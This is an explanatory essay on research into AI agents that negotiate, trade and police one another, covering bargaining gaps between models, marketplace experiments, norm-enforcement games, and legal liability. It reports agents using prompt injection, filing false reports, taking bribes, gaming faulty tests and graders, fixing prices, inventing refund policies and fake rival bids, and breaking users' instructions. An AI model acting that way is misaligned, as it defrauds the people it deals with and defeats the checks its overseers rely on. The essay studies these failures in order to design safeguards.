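*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much money a weaker agent costs its user. Nine language models bargained over 50 real products, drawn from a set of 100 that included electronics, vehicles and houses. Every model played buyer and seller against every other model and against itself. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The buyer had one of five budgets, from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price.

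To isolate the effect of the model, they compared 39 negotiations that every pairing below had completed:

| Buyer | Seller | Average discount | Change in the average price paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | baseline |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | about 2% more |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | about 1% more |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 14% less |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | 7% less |

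Zhu and colleagues describe the last column as the seller's lost earnings, but it measures lost revenue, and the loss of profit can be much larger. If a car costs a dealer 80,000 dollars and has a list price of 100,000, a 6.1% discount leaves a profit of 13,900 and a 17.4% discount leaves 2,600. Giving the larger discount instead of the smaller one loses the dealer 14% or less of the price but more than 80% of the profit.

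The choice of seller model affected the average discount more than the choice of buyer model did. With GPT-3.5 as the seller, the discount varied by only 2.6 percentage points between the best and worst buyers, compared with up to 14.9 points between sellers when GPT-3.5 was the buyer.

All these models are old, but newer ones show a similar gap. In *Project Deal* (2026), 69 Anthropic employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for a week. Claude first asked each person what to trade, what prices to seek and how to bargain. The agents then bargained on the office chat system without consulting anyone. They made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, in the market where employees actually exchanged the goods.

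The researchers also ran three other versions of the market. In two of the four, a coin toss decided whether a person's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals. A broken folding bicycle sold for 65 dollars when Opus was the seller and for 38 when Haiku was, to the same buyer. The average effects on an item's price were smaller:

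| What changed | Estimated effect on price | Clearly more than chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Seller has Opus instead of Haiku | +$2.68 | Yes |
| Buyer has Opus instead of Haiku | −$2.45 | Yes |
| Seller asks for aggressive bargaining | about +$1, allowing for the higher asking price | No |
| Buyer asks for aggressive bargaining | +$0.56 | No |

The median price was only 12 dollars, so a difference of 2.50 dollars is substantial, but people hardly noticed it. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant that it favoured neither side, and gave deals by Opus an average of 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them.

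The comparison between models is stronger than the comparison between instructions, because models were assigned at random but people chose their own instructions. Someone who asks an agent to haggle hard may also want different things from someone who asks it to be nice. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) reduced this problem by rerunning a market dozens of times with different models and instructions. Employees in six offices each brought a book to exchange, and agents traded on their behalf after a short chat. The model again made more difference than the instructions.

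More capable agents also better protect users from plainly bad deals. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compared agents with a rational benchmark in simulated supply-chain bargaining and found that more capable models achieved more of the possible gains and more reliably avoided contracts that would lose them money.

### How agents lose their users' money

Zhu and colleagues told their buyer agents never to exceed the budget and their seller agents never to sell below cost. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded the budget in 11.8% of cases and sold below cost in 7.9%. The better models broke these rules less often, but none followed them every time. Most violations occurred when the buyer's budget was low, so the agents were least reliable for the people who could least afford to overspend.

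Some buyer agents with large budgets paid more than the retail price. This often happened after the seller asked about their budget and they answered truthfully, although their instructions said not to reveal it unless necessary. The seller then raised its price towards that figure. Agents with large budgets also tended to accept the first price they could afford, and average discounts were nearly nine percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest.

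A real user might reasonably give an agent a high spending limit just to avoid a failed purchase, but these agents treated the limit more like a target.

Agents that can choose between many sellers should be harder to overcharge, because they can easily ask another seller for a better offer. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) tested this in a simulated market built at Microsoft, with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. Customers' agents searched for restaurants or contractors, questioned the businesses' agents, received offers and paid. A purchase was worth twice the average price of the items if it met all the customer's requirements, and nothing if it missed one. If a meal typically costs 10 dollars, paying 9 for a suitable one gains the customer 11, while paying 9 at a restaurant without the required parking loses 9.

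The best models came close to the highest possible gains when the search returned the three best matches, but did worse when it returned more. In the larger restaurant market, going from three search results to a hundred reduced customers' gains by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw.

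The agents also rarely waited to compare offers. Depending on the model and market, they accepted the first offer 60–100% of the time and rarely accepted the third. GPT-4.1 waited most often, but in the contractor market it still accepted the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%. Bansal and colleagues suspect this partly explains why outcomes worsened when agents saw more search results, since talking to more unsuitable businesses makes a poor first offer more likely. A business dealing with such agents has more to gain from answering quickly than from lowering its prices.

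Some businesses in the experiment also lied in their descriptions. They invented awards, customer reviews or health scares about their rivals, or used prompt injection (text disguised as system instructions). Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4o and two small open-weight models were vulnerable to several of these tricks, and prompt injection often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business.

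### Do hard bargainers exploit agreeable agents?

The largest body of direct evidence comes from an MIT competition described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025). Each of the 253 entrants wrote instructions for a negotiating agent. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so only the instructions differed. The agents negotiated about 120,000 times over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer. Another model scored each set of instructions for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and attention to one's own interests).

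When negotiations ended in a deal, warm agents got less and dominant agents got more. But warm agents reached deals more often, which more than made up for their worse terms in the negotiations over leases and jobs, where the sides could trade concessions on several issues. To illustrate, an agent that reaches a deal in 80% of its negotiations and gets 45 points from each deal would average 36 points per negotiation, while one that reaches a deal in 60% and gets 55 points would average 33.

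Warm agents got worse terms, but not necessarily because they gave anything away. They closed some deals that colder agents would have lost, and those deals were probably the hardest, with the least to divide. The people whose instructions made agents warm may also have differed from the others in other ways that affected the results.

The agent that took the most from its opponents used prompt injection to make them reveal their positions, then answered any worse offer with "how am I supposed to do that?" Its opponents' ratings of the experience put it in the bottom 4% of all agents. The opponents' vulnerability had little to do with how honest or friendly they were, since the attack made them give up their secrets despite their instructions.

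In a game by Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, agents differed in their goals as well as their style. Six parties negotiated over a project such as an airport, with five issues and 720 possible deals. A deal needed the consent of at least five parties, including the project's proposer and its funder, and only about 55 deals could get it. Each agent was to choose deals that maximized

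w_i·S_i + Σ w_j·S_j,

where S_i is its own score, S_j is its estimate of another party's score, and the weights w express how much it cares about each. A compromising agent gave its own score no more weight than anyone else's. A greedy agent gave its own far more weight, and a saboteur gave its victim's score a negative weight. The prompts expressed these weights in ordinary language, such as an instruction to accommodate others.

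The greedy agents could shift the compromising agents' proposals towards deals that favoured the greedy side. A saboteur could build a coalition against one party. The compromising agents were not told that anyone had different instructions. They treated a refusal to move as information about what the others needed, which is sensible when partners are sincere but leads to worse deals when they are greedy. Most of these agents ran on GPT-4, and stronger models may be less likely to take such refusals at face value.

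People are often better than other agents at this kind of pressure. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) cites experiments in which people exploited language models through persistence and manipulative prompts, and in which models conceded where a person would have held out. According to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026), Wall Street Journal journalists talked an AI shopkeeper into giving away its entire stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish.

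An agreeable agent can therefore lose badly, but mostly to persistence, manipulation or a more capable opponent. An aggressive tone by itself achieved little in Project Deal. An agent can also be pleasant and still keep firm limits. The best all-round agent in the MIT competition was instructed to work out its goals, acceptable prices and walk-away point before it started talking, and to keep that analysis secret. It reached agreement 81% of the time and ranked in the top 7% for the value it claimed and the top 3% for how its opponents felt afterwards. Its instructions combined the two habits of the ultimatum game, looking for deals that suit both sides and deciding in advance which ones to refuse.

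This suggests that many current losses come from poor preparation and could be avoided without making agents less fair. Learning agents still face a trade-off between exploitability and robustness, because an agent with firm limits loses some deals when its opponent is equally firm.

### Loyalty to the user or fairness to both sides

Should an agent that could take nearly all the gains from a deal do so? In American law, a human agent must be loyal to the person they represent, and a seller's agent who quietly lowered the price out of sympathy for the buyer would break that duty. The case for holding software to the same standard is strong because users can't easily check whether it is loyal. Participants in Project Deal barely noticed when a weaker model got them worse prices, so they would be unlikely to notice an agent that gave away a few dollars on principle.

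The same evidence also supports the view that unequal agents make deals unfair. People with weaker agents can't object to a disadvantage they can't see, and Anthropic warns that such gaps could reinforce existing inequalities. The price advantage also only moves money between buyer and seller. Giving the seller Opus raised the price by $2.68, and giving the buyer Opus lowered it by $2.45, so if both upgrade, the price barely changes and both have paid for a better model. Each still has a reason to upgrade whatever the other does, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

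A duty of fairness would require a rule for what counts as fair, however, and the parties may disagree about which rule to use. An agent that chose one itself might concede a point that its user wanted to win. An agent that always sought equal gains would also reward an opponent for understating how much it gains.

One compromise is to let an agent push for its own side's terms as long as it is honest about the facts. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers from making false statements of material fact to the other side, but by convention, what a client would settle for doesn't count as a material fact. A lawyer may therefore bluff about the lowest acceptable price but may not invent a rival offer. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave, Claude should similarly be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation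 without representing that party's interests.

This would rule out invented fallbacks, but it would do little for people with weaker agents. Opus could get 65 dollars for the bicycle without lying, by asking for about 75 and then splitting the difference with a buyer who offered 55.

One neutral model could also serve both parties. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* studies a model that talks briefly with each party, infers its interests and acts on both sets of interests. This removes the contest between unequal agents, but each party can still misreport its interests to the mediator, and the mediator's owner may have interests too. The paper cites Lina Khan and David Pozen, who objected in 2019 that a profit-making platform can't reconcile a duty of loyalty to its users with its duty to its shareholders. They feared that calling platforms fiduciaries would mainly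 delay stricter regulation.

Fairness could also come from the rules of the market, which would let each agent remain loyal to its user. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers auctions as a way to allocate resources fairly among agents. If the winner pays the second-best price, as in the telephone auction, skill at haggling stops mattering. An agent would still need to know what its user wants. After the five-minute chats in Project Swap, agents asked which of two books their user would prefer were right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

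## Enforcing rules among AI agents that may collude or take bribes

A second-price auction rewards honest bids, but it stops working if the bidders agree beforehand what to bid. Authorities try to break up such agreements. Police question two suspects in separate rooms because each suspect's silence protects the other. Competition authorities run leniency programmes, which spare the first member of a cartel (a group of firms that agree not to compete) to report the others. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) gives the example of a group of truck makers that the European Commission fined 2.93 billion euros in 2016 for coordinating prices. One member, MAN, paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel.

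Suppose two firms would each earn another 10 million euros from their cartel, with a 20% chance that investigators will discover it and fine each firm 30 million. The expected fine is 6 million, so each firm expects to gain 4 million by staying silent. Without leniency, a firm that reported the cartel would pay the full fine, so neither reports.

Now suppose the first firm to report pays no fine. A firm that stays silent while the other reports loses 30 million. If both report, each has an even chance of being first and loses 15 million on average. If q is the chance that the other firm reports, silence is worth 4(1 − q) − 30q million and reporting is worth −15q million, so a firm does better to report once q exceeds about 21%. Leniency works by giving each firm a reason to distrust the other, though two firms that trusted each other completely would still stay silent.

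### When better cooperation does harm

Agents that are good at building trust would be harder to divide in this way. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), which set out a research programme for teaching AI systems to cooperate, warns that this skill can also serve harmful groups. Cryptocurrencies and the reputation systems of online black markets, for example, help criminals cooperate.

Price-fixing shows how cooperation can benefit everyone who takes part and still do more harm than good. Suppose three sellers buy snacks for 1 dollar each and sell them to a total of 100 customers for 1.50 each. If they agree to charge 2.50 and 70 customers still buy, the sellers' total profit rises from 50 dollars to 105. Those 70 customers pay 70 dollars more. If the other 30 valued the snack at 2 dollars on average, they lose about 15 dollars in benefit, so customers lose 85 dollars in total while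 the sellers gain 55.

Skills that help agents cooperate can also help them coerce. An agent that understands what others want can use that knowledge to find a good deal or to exploit a weakness, and an agent that can commit to a promise can also commit to a threat. Coercion isn't always bad, though. A contract helps two parties cooperate partly because a court will punish whoever breaks it.

*Open Problems* still defends the hypothesis that large, widely shared gains in cooperative skill usually do good. Cooperation directly benefits those who cooperate, while harm to outsiders is a side effect that may not occur. Gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out if everyone makes them, as when two chess players both improve. Large cooperative groups also seem to have done better than small parasitic ones in biological and human history.

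The argument about direct benefits is weakest when there are few cooperators and many outsiders. Three sellers can agree on a price much more easily than a hundred customers can agree on a boycott, even if all their agents are equally skilled. *Open Problems* concedes that the balance depends on the setting and suggests looking for tools that help cooperation more than coercion, such as trusted mediators and contracts that bind several parties at once.

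### Four steps that a dishonest agent can corrupt

Enforcing a rule takes four steps. Other AI agents may have to carry out some of them, because people can't read everything that thousands of agents write to each other.

| Step | What it requires | How dishonesty can corrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Someone notices a breach and reports it | An agent reports innocent rivals or protects an ally |
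| Judge | Someone decides whether a breach took place | A judge approves work that breaks the rules |
| Sanction | Someone imposes a penalty that outweighs the gain | An enforcer accepts a payment and reduces the penalty |
| Appeal | Someone corrects wrong decisions | An agent contests sound decisions, or an official ignores honest complaints |

### False reports against rivals

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, let language-model agents report each other in three simulated settings: marketing on social media, competition between chatbots, and fishing in a shared lake. Half the agents were meant to follow the rules. The other half either ran on models trained on bad advice and insecure code or had instructions to win at all costs. In the simplest version, any report removed the reported agent, which then earned nothing for the rest of the game.

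In marketing and chatbot competition, the badly trained agents filed many false reports, although their training had nothing to do with reporting. Good agents were removed almost as fast as bad ones. In fishing, the same models mostly reported real offenders. A marketing agent gains when any competitor is removed, honest or not, but a fishing agent gains most when agents that overfish are removed. The agents seem to have reported those whose removal would benefit them.

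Ye and Steinhardt then tried four improvements. In the first, a small language model checks each report before anyone is removed. This helps, but a false reporter loses nothing and can try again. A harsher version removes any reporter whose report fails the check, which also punishes honest mistakes.

The other two versions give each agent a reputation. If the checker has confirmed v of an agent's reports and rejected f, its reputation is

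(2 + v) / (3 + v + f).

A new agent starts at 2/3. The checker examines an accused agent only when the reputations behind the reports against it add up to at least 2/3, so a new agent can trigger a check alone, but an agent with a poor record can't. The weakness is that an agent can offset false reports with true ones. In the final version, each false report therefore costs more than the last: f becomes k × (1 + 2 + … + f). With k = 3, an agent that files equal numbers of true and false reports has these reputations:

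| Reports so far | Equal weights | False reports count triple | Escalating penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 5 true, 5 false | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| 50 true, 50 false | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.01 |

Ye and Steinhardt scored each version by how well it removed bad agents while sparing good ones. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random. With the badly trained models, the scores were:

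| Version | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any report removes its target | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Check first, remove false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Reputation | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Reputation with escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

The version with escalating penalties came first or second in 11 of 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent. Removing false reporters worked best in several cases where bad agents had instructions to abuse the reports, but in one case it did worse than chance. A designer who doesn't know what kind of dishonesty to expect would do better with escalating penalties.

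Those penalties are hard on honest agents with poor judgement. An agent whose first three reports are all mistaken drops from 0.67 to 0.10, although it loses only its influence and stays in the game. Removal is permanent in every version, and no agent can appeal. Ye and Steinhardt note that a sophisticated adversary might target the checker itself, a case they didn't test.

### Leaders who accept payments

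An honest report achieves little if the enforcer is corrupt. *When Transparency Backfires* (Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) studies this problem with a game that Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues designed for people in 2017. In each of 15 rounds, five agents receive 10 points each and decide how much to put into a common pool. Suppose the pool gives every agent half a point for each point in it. If all five contribute everything, each gets 25 points. A free rider, which contributes nothing while the others contribute everything, gets 30, so a fine of more than 5 points would leave it worse off than if it had contributed everything too.

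Baltaji and Varshney ran 4,320 games with GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 in which one agent was the leader and could fine the others. They varied the leader's instructions, its power to fine and the return from the pool. In some games, members could also offer the leader private payments with a note attached. The leader could accept a payment and still fine the payer.

GPT leaders were lenient with members that paid. Leaders told to maximize only their own payoff fined free riders 7.7 points on average when the free riders offered no payment and 1.8 when they offered one. Leaders told to put the group first fined them 2.3 and 0.7 points, respectively. In these games, an agent gains between 3 and 7 points by contributing nothing, depending on the return from the pool. An average fine of 7.7 points is larger than that gain, but a fine of 1.8 plus a one-point payment is smaller.

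Claude members hardly ever offered payments, but their groups still did worse when payments were possible. The drop was significant under leaders that served only themselves. Those leaders imposed larger fines when payments were possible, and their members contributed less. Fines destroy points, so a leader can harm its group by being too strict as well as too lenient.

In further games, Baltaji and Varshney replaced one member with a program that contributed nothing and offered the leader one point every round. They also ran every kind of game with and without a public record of contributions, offers to the leader, and the leader's replies and fines. The table gives the group's average earnings per round, first without the record and then with it. A group that contributed nothing and paid no fines would earn 50.

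| Model and leader's instructions | No private payments | Private payments | Payments and a bribing free rider |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, own payoff | 92.5, 98.4 | 84.7, 78.5 | 72.2, 61.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, group first | 97.2, 98.3 | 91.8, 90.0 | 74.7, 72.1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, own payoff | 83.3, 81.8 | 73.7, 76.5 | 60.7, 58.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, group first | 65.6, 70.0 | 63.2, 69.0 | 61.5, 56.2 |

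The public record did little harm in games without payments, but it lowered earnings in every group with the bribing free rider. For GPT leaders that put the group first, the drop could be due to chance. Members of GPT groups could see in the record that a free rider could pay one point and escape a serious fine. Their own offers rose 9 to 16 times, from a very low level, and in two of the three types of GPT group they roughly halved their contributions. Claude members didn't start to pay, but many contributed less after seeing another member contribute nothing, even when the leader fined that member.

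Transparency usually helps because someone can act on what it reveals. Here, members could see that the leader was corrupt but couldn't replace it, so they mainly learned from the record that bribery worked. Baltaji and Varshney cite other work in which elections improved the results of AI groups. They also cite a study in which leaders with a salary to protect made private deals with voters, so elections have weaknesses too.

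Refusing payments had a better effect. When GPT leaders declined an offer, the member that made it contributed 1.2 to 3.2 points more in the next round. A designer could therefore block all payments to enforcers before deciding what to publish. Members saw contributions, offers and fines together, so the experiment can't show which part of the record caused the harm.

### Cheating that spreads through shared work

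Judges can also let cheating spread without taking any payment. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so that correct code always failed it. The instructions told agents not to tailor code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete, so an agent could pass the wrong test only by cheating. The study included 17 experiments and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it played. Most ran on GPT-5.6 Luna.

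When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The effect of seeing one accepted cheat varied widely by model. GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%, while GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

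One sentence in the instructions, saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, was enough to start agents cheating without an example of cheating to copy. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence.

Rejecting a cheat kept it out of the accepted work but didn't stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Of the agents that then saw the cheats in the record, 34% cheated. Vaid suggests that agents copy cheats because an accepted cheat looks like permission and any cheat shows how to pass. Rejection removes the permission, but other agents can still see the method. Deleting rejected cheats from the record might work better, but Vaid didn't test this.

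Other safeguards had very different effects on GPT-5.6 Luna:

| Safeguard | Cheated without it | Cheated with it |
|---|---|---|
| A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| A note that the test is known to be faulty | 95% | 81% |
| An honest teammate's note in the record | 96% | 93% |
| An honest teammate's warning in the team chat, when the cheat had no label | 64% | 21% |
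| Warnings from honest agents in networks of 256 | 30% | 12% |

Warnings worked better before the system had accepted a cheat. In another experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the system had already accepted it. An appeal that comes after a wrong decision therefore has much more cheating to correct.

In the networks, each agent saw the code of six neighbours. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule. In a separate experiment, agents that had seen cheating accepted were more likely to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation (70% against 32%), but the difference nearly vanished when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

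These rates are hard to apply elsewhere because honest work could never pass the faulty test, and agents that can succeed honestly have less reason to copy a cheat. Cheating has also spread, however, in a group that could succeed without it. Google DeepMind had 100 agents work on 71 open mathematical problems, with a shared library of successful submissions. According to tbreak, the agents had solved 37 problems when one found a flaw in the automatic grader, and they then used the flaw to pass the remaining 34 in 27 minutes. Import AI (2026) quotes the researchers' finding that some agents were reluctant at first but gave in to competitive pressure.

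About 24% of the agents acted as whistleblowers. They checked the false proofs, warned others and filed complaints. But they could not remove a false proof, and nobody was actively monitoring the complaints.

Whistleblowers may be rarer outside experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes misbehaviour that spread among agents through a message board, and finds no evidence so far that any agent tried to report or stop it. Agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that read it may have been the least likely to object.

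### Truth-tellers and investigators

A designer might try to improve a dishonest group by adding agents that always tell the truth. *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception* (Song, Sarkadi and Han, 2026) compares adding these truth-tellers with adding investigators, which also tell the truth but give up some of their payoff to check what others say. The paper simulates 900 simple agents that copy more successful neighbours. With the main settings, a deceiver gains 0.1 from a truth-teller, and an investigator gains 0.15 from a deceiver. A truth-teller ends up 0.25 ahead of an investigator because it doesn't give up payoff for checks. Each strategy beats one and loses to another, as in rock-paper-scissors, so the population keeps cycling among the three.

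Song and colleagues then fixed the behaviour of some agents and measured what the others did. The table shows where each addition had its largest effect in three types of network.

| Network | Fixed truth-tellers | Deceivers among the rest | Fixed investigators | Truth-tellers among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with four neighbours each | 13% | 85.1% | 29% | 66.0% |
| Everyone linked to everyone | 30% | 70.0% | 20% | 80.0% |
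| A few agents with very many links | 2% | 88.8% | 1% | 74.1% |

Adding truth-tellers increased deception because it gave deceivers reliable victims. Adding investigators increased truth-telling, but adding more beyond a certain point had less effect.

Much of this follows from the cycle. If some agents always use one strategy, that helps whichever strategy beats it. Truth-tellers therefore help deceivers, and investigators help truth-tellers, which benefit from the checks without doing any checking themselves. The model also assumes that investigators never make mistakes. It supports checking claims over just adding true ones, but the percentages don't show how many investigators a real system needs.

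Song and colleagues also report that a penalty for exposed deceivers doesn't stabilize honesty. Their formula gives a deceiver a payoff of −0.15 × (1 − ε) against an investigator, where ε is the penalty. A larger ε therefore reduces the deceiver's loss, from 0.15 at ε = 0 to 0.03 at ε = 0.8. The result doesn't show whether a penalty that increases the deceiver's loss would stabilize honesty.

### Price cartels between AI sellers

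Language-model agents have formed cartels without being told to. Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School, working with the company Andon Labs, had 20 models each run a simulated vending-machine business for a year. Each agent started with $500 and instructions to maximize profit. The instructions neither encouraged nor forbade misconduct. In some runs, four agents shared a market and could email each other.

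Harvard's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) describes agents that refused refunds by calling defects normal product variation, and invented company policies to avoid handling returns. Three agents fixed prices together under the name Bay Street Triumvirate, until one found another undercutting the agreed price and called it a "declaration of war". Agents also paid for the computing they used to think, and some began to dismiss refund requests without considering them. These examples don't show how often agents behave this way.

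Nair (2026), in *Who Is the Defendant When an AI Agent Acts Autonomously?*, attributes findings of misdescribed defects, invented policies and coordinated prices to a May 2026 study from New York University's Program on Corporate Compliance and Enforcement. Soltes and Jung reported matching findings in April, so this is probably the same research.

Agents also cheat their fellow cartel members. In a July 2026 test by Andon Labs, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to accept a minimum price and immediately undercut them. Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, according to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026), and finished with a record average balance of $11,182. Breaking a price-fixing agreement is good for customers, and leniency programmes similarly reward members who turn against a cartel. But an agent that betrays a cartel isn't necessarily honest. Claude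 Opus 5 also invented rival bids when it bargained with suppliers, as TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports.

Coordination can fail without any betrayal. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), one seller raised its price to $1.65 to see whether a rival would follow. The rival, which had less information, kept its price unchanged, and the first seller began undercutting it.

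Collusion is harder to prosecute when sellers never discuss prices, because competition law generally forbids agreements rather than high prices themselves. Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found that AI traders can learn to collude profitably without the explicit coordination that the law forbids, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Confessions don't help in such cases, because there may be no agreement to confess.

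A platform could also weaken a cartel by changing how it ranks products, without anyone having to prove that the cartel exists. According to the University of Washington's *When AI Algorithms Conspire*, ranking products to maximize revenue helps sellers keep prices high, because shoppers continue to see the expensive products.

Low prices don't guarantee honest dealing either. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) studied sellers that, like mechanics, know better than their customers what the customers need. Prices were lower than in comparable experiments with people, but sellers got away with widespread fraud in repeated dealings because the customers' agents seemed to look mostly at the price.

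### Proving intent and finding a defendant

A prosecutor who charges a person with fraud usually has to prove a guilty state of mind, such as knowing that a statement was false. Soltes says that the vending agents' reasoning logs can sometimes read like evidence of such a state of mind. But these logs don't reliably show why a model acted, and a court can't fine or imprison a program in any way that matters to it. The shop owner may have asked for more profit without knowing that the agent would invent policies to get it, and the developer may never have heard of the shop.

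Nair argues that American policy is written as if this problem did not exist. An executive order of June 2026 directs prosecutors to prioritize crimes committed with AI, but it treats agents as tools that people use. This approach works when someone orders an agent to break into a computer, but much less well when the agent itself chooses an illegal method.

Lawyers for businesses see less of a gap. Shumaker's *9 Insidious Ways that AI Agents Increase Your Risk* advises companies that they remain responsible for any task they delegate to an agent. That responsibility is enough for many civil claims, because a customer owed a refund doesn't have to prove that anyone intended to withhold it. The difficulty is greatest for crimes that require intent.

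A user's consent alone doesn't determine what an AI agent may do to others. In a case reported by the National Law Review, a user had allowed an agent to enter a password-protected account on a shopping site, but the court found that the agent also needed the site operator's authorization.

Soltes considers holding the managers who oversee an agent responsible, which would give them a reason to supervise it. He objects that much of the saving from an autonomous agent disappears if a person has to check every decision. Random checks could reduce that cost. If wrongly refusing a refund saves a shop 20 dollars and an inspector examines one refusal in ten, any penalty above 200 dollars makes the practice unprofitable. Such a penalty needs no proof of intent, but the inspector must be able to tell a wrongful refusal from a fair one.

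Another proposal is to hold developers liable, since they train the model and can correct a fault for all its users at once. The US Federal Trade Commission has used a doctrine that makes a supplier liable for giving others the means to deceive. Two commissioners objected to applying it to an AI tool, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Polk. One, Andrew Ferguson, argued that the doctrine had traditionally covered inherently deceptive products whose suppliers knew of the misuse or had reason to expect it. Without that limit, he said, it could apply to pencils and billboards. Both feared that this use of the doctrine would discourage innovation.

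The comparison with pencils is fair for a tool that writes whatever its user requests, but weaker for an agent that invents a policy when its user asked only for profit, because a pencil never chooses what to write. Once tests have shown that a model does this, its developer has reason to expect it. But a developer can't foresee every business that will use the model, so holding it solely liable might lead it to withdraw useful products, and would give deployers less reason to be careful.

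Burgess (2026), in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, argues that because nobody can guarantee what an autonomous agent will do, whoever relies on its promises is responsible for that choice and should have alternatives ready. This is sensible advice for an engineer choosing suppliers, but as a legal rule it would make a cheated customer bear the loss even when the customer had no way to check the promise. Burgess treats moral blame as a separate matter for people and the law to decide.

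Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2025 that developers should build agents to obey the law even when users want them to break it. The law could place duties on agents directly, without giving them rights, so that a court could ask whether an agent broke the law before deciding which person should pay. This would help when nobody ordered the agent to break the law. But laws are often vague and differ between countries, and when they conflict, someone has to decide which ones an agent must follow.

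Instructing an agent to obey is also not enough by itself. Vaid's agents all had an explicit rule against cheating, and most GPT-5.6 Luna agents broke it after seeing a teammate succeed by cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule every time, so reliable obedience is possible at least in that setting. A developer who promised a law-following agent would have to show that it still obeys the law when the agents around it break it.
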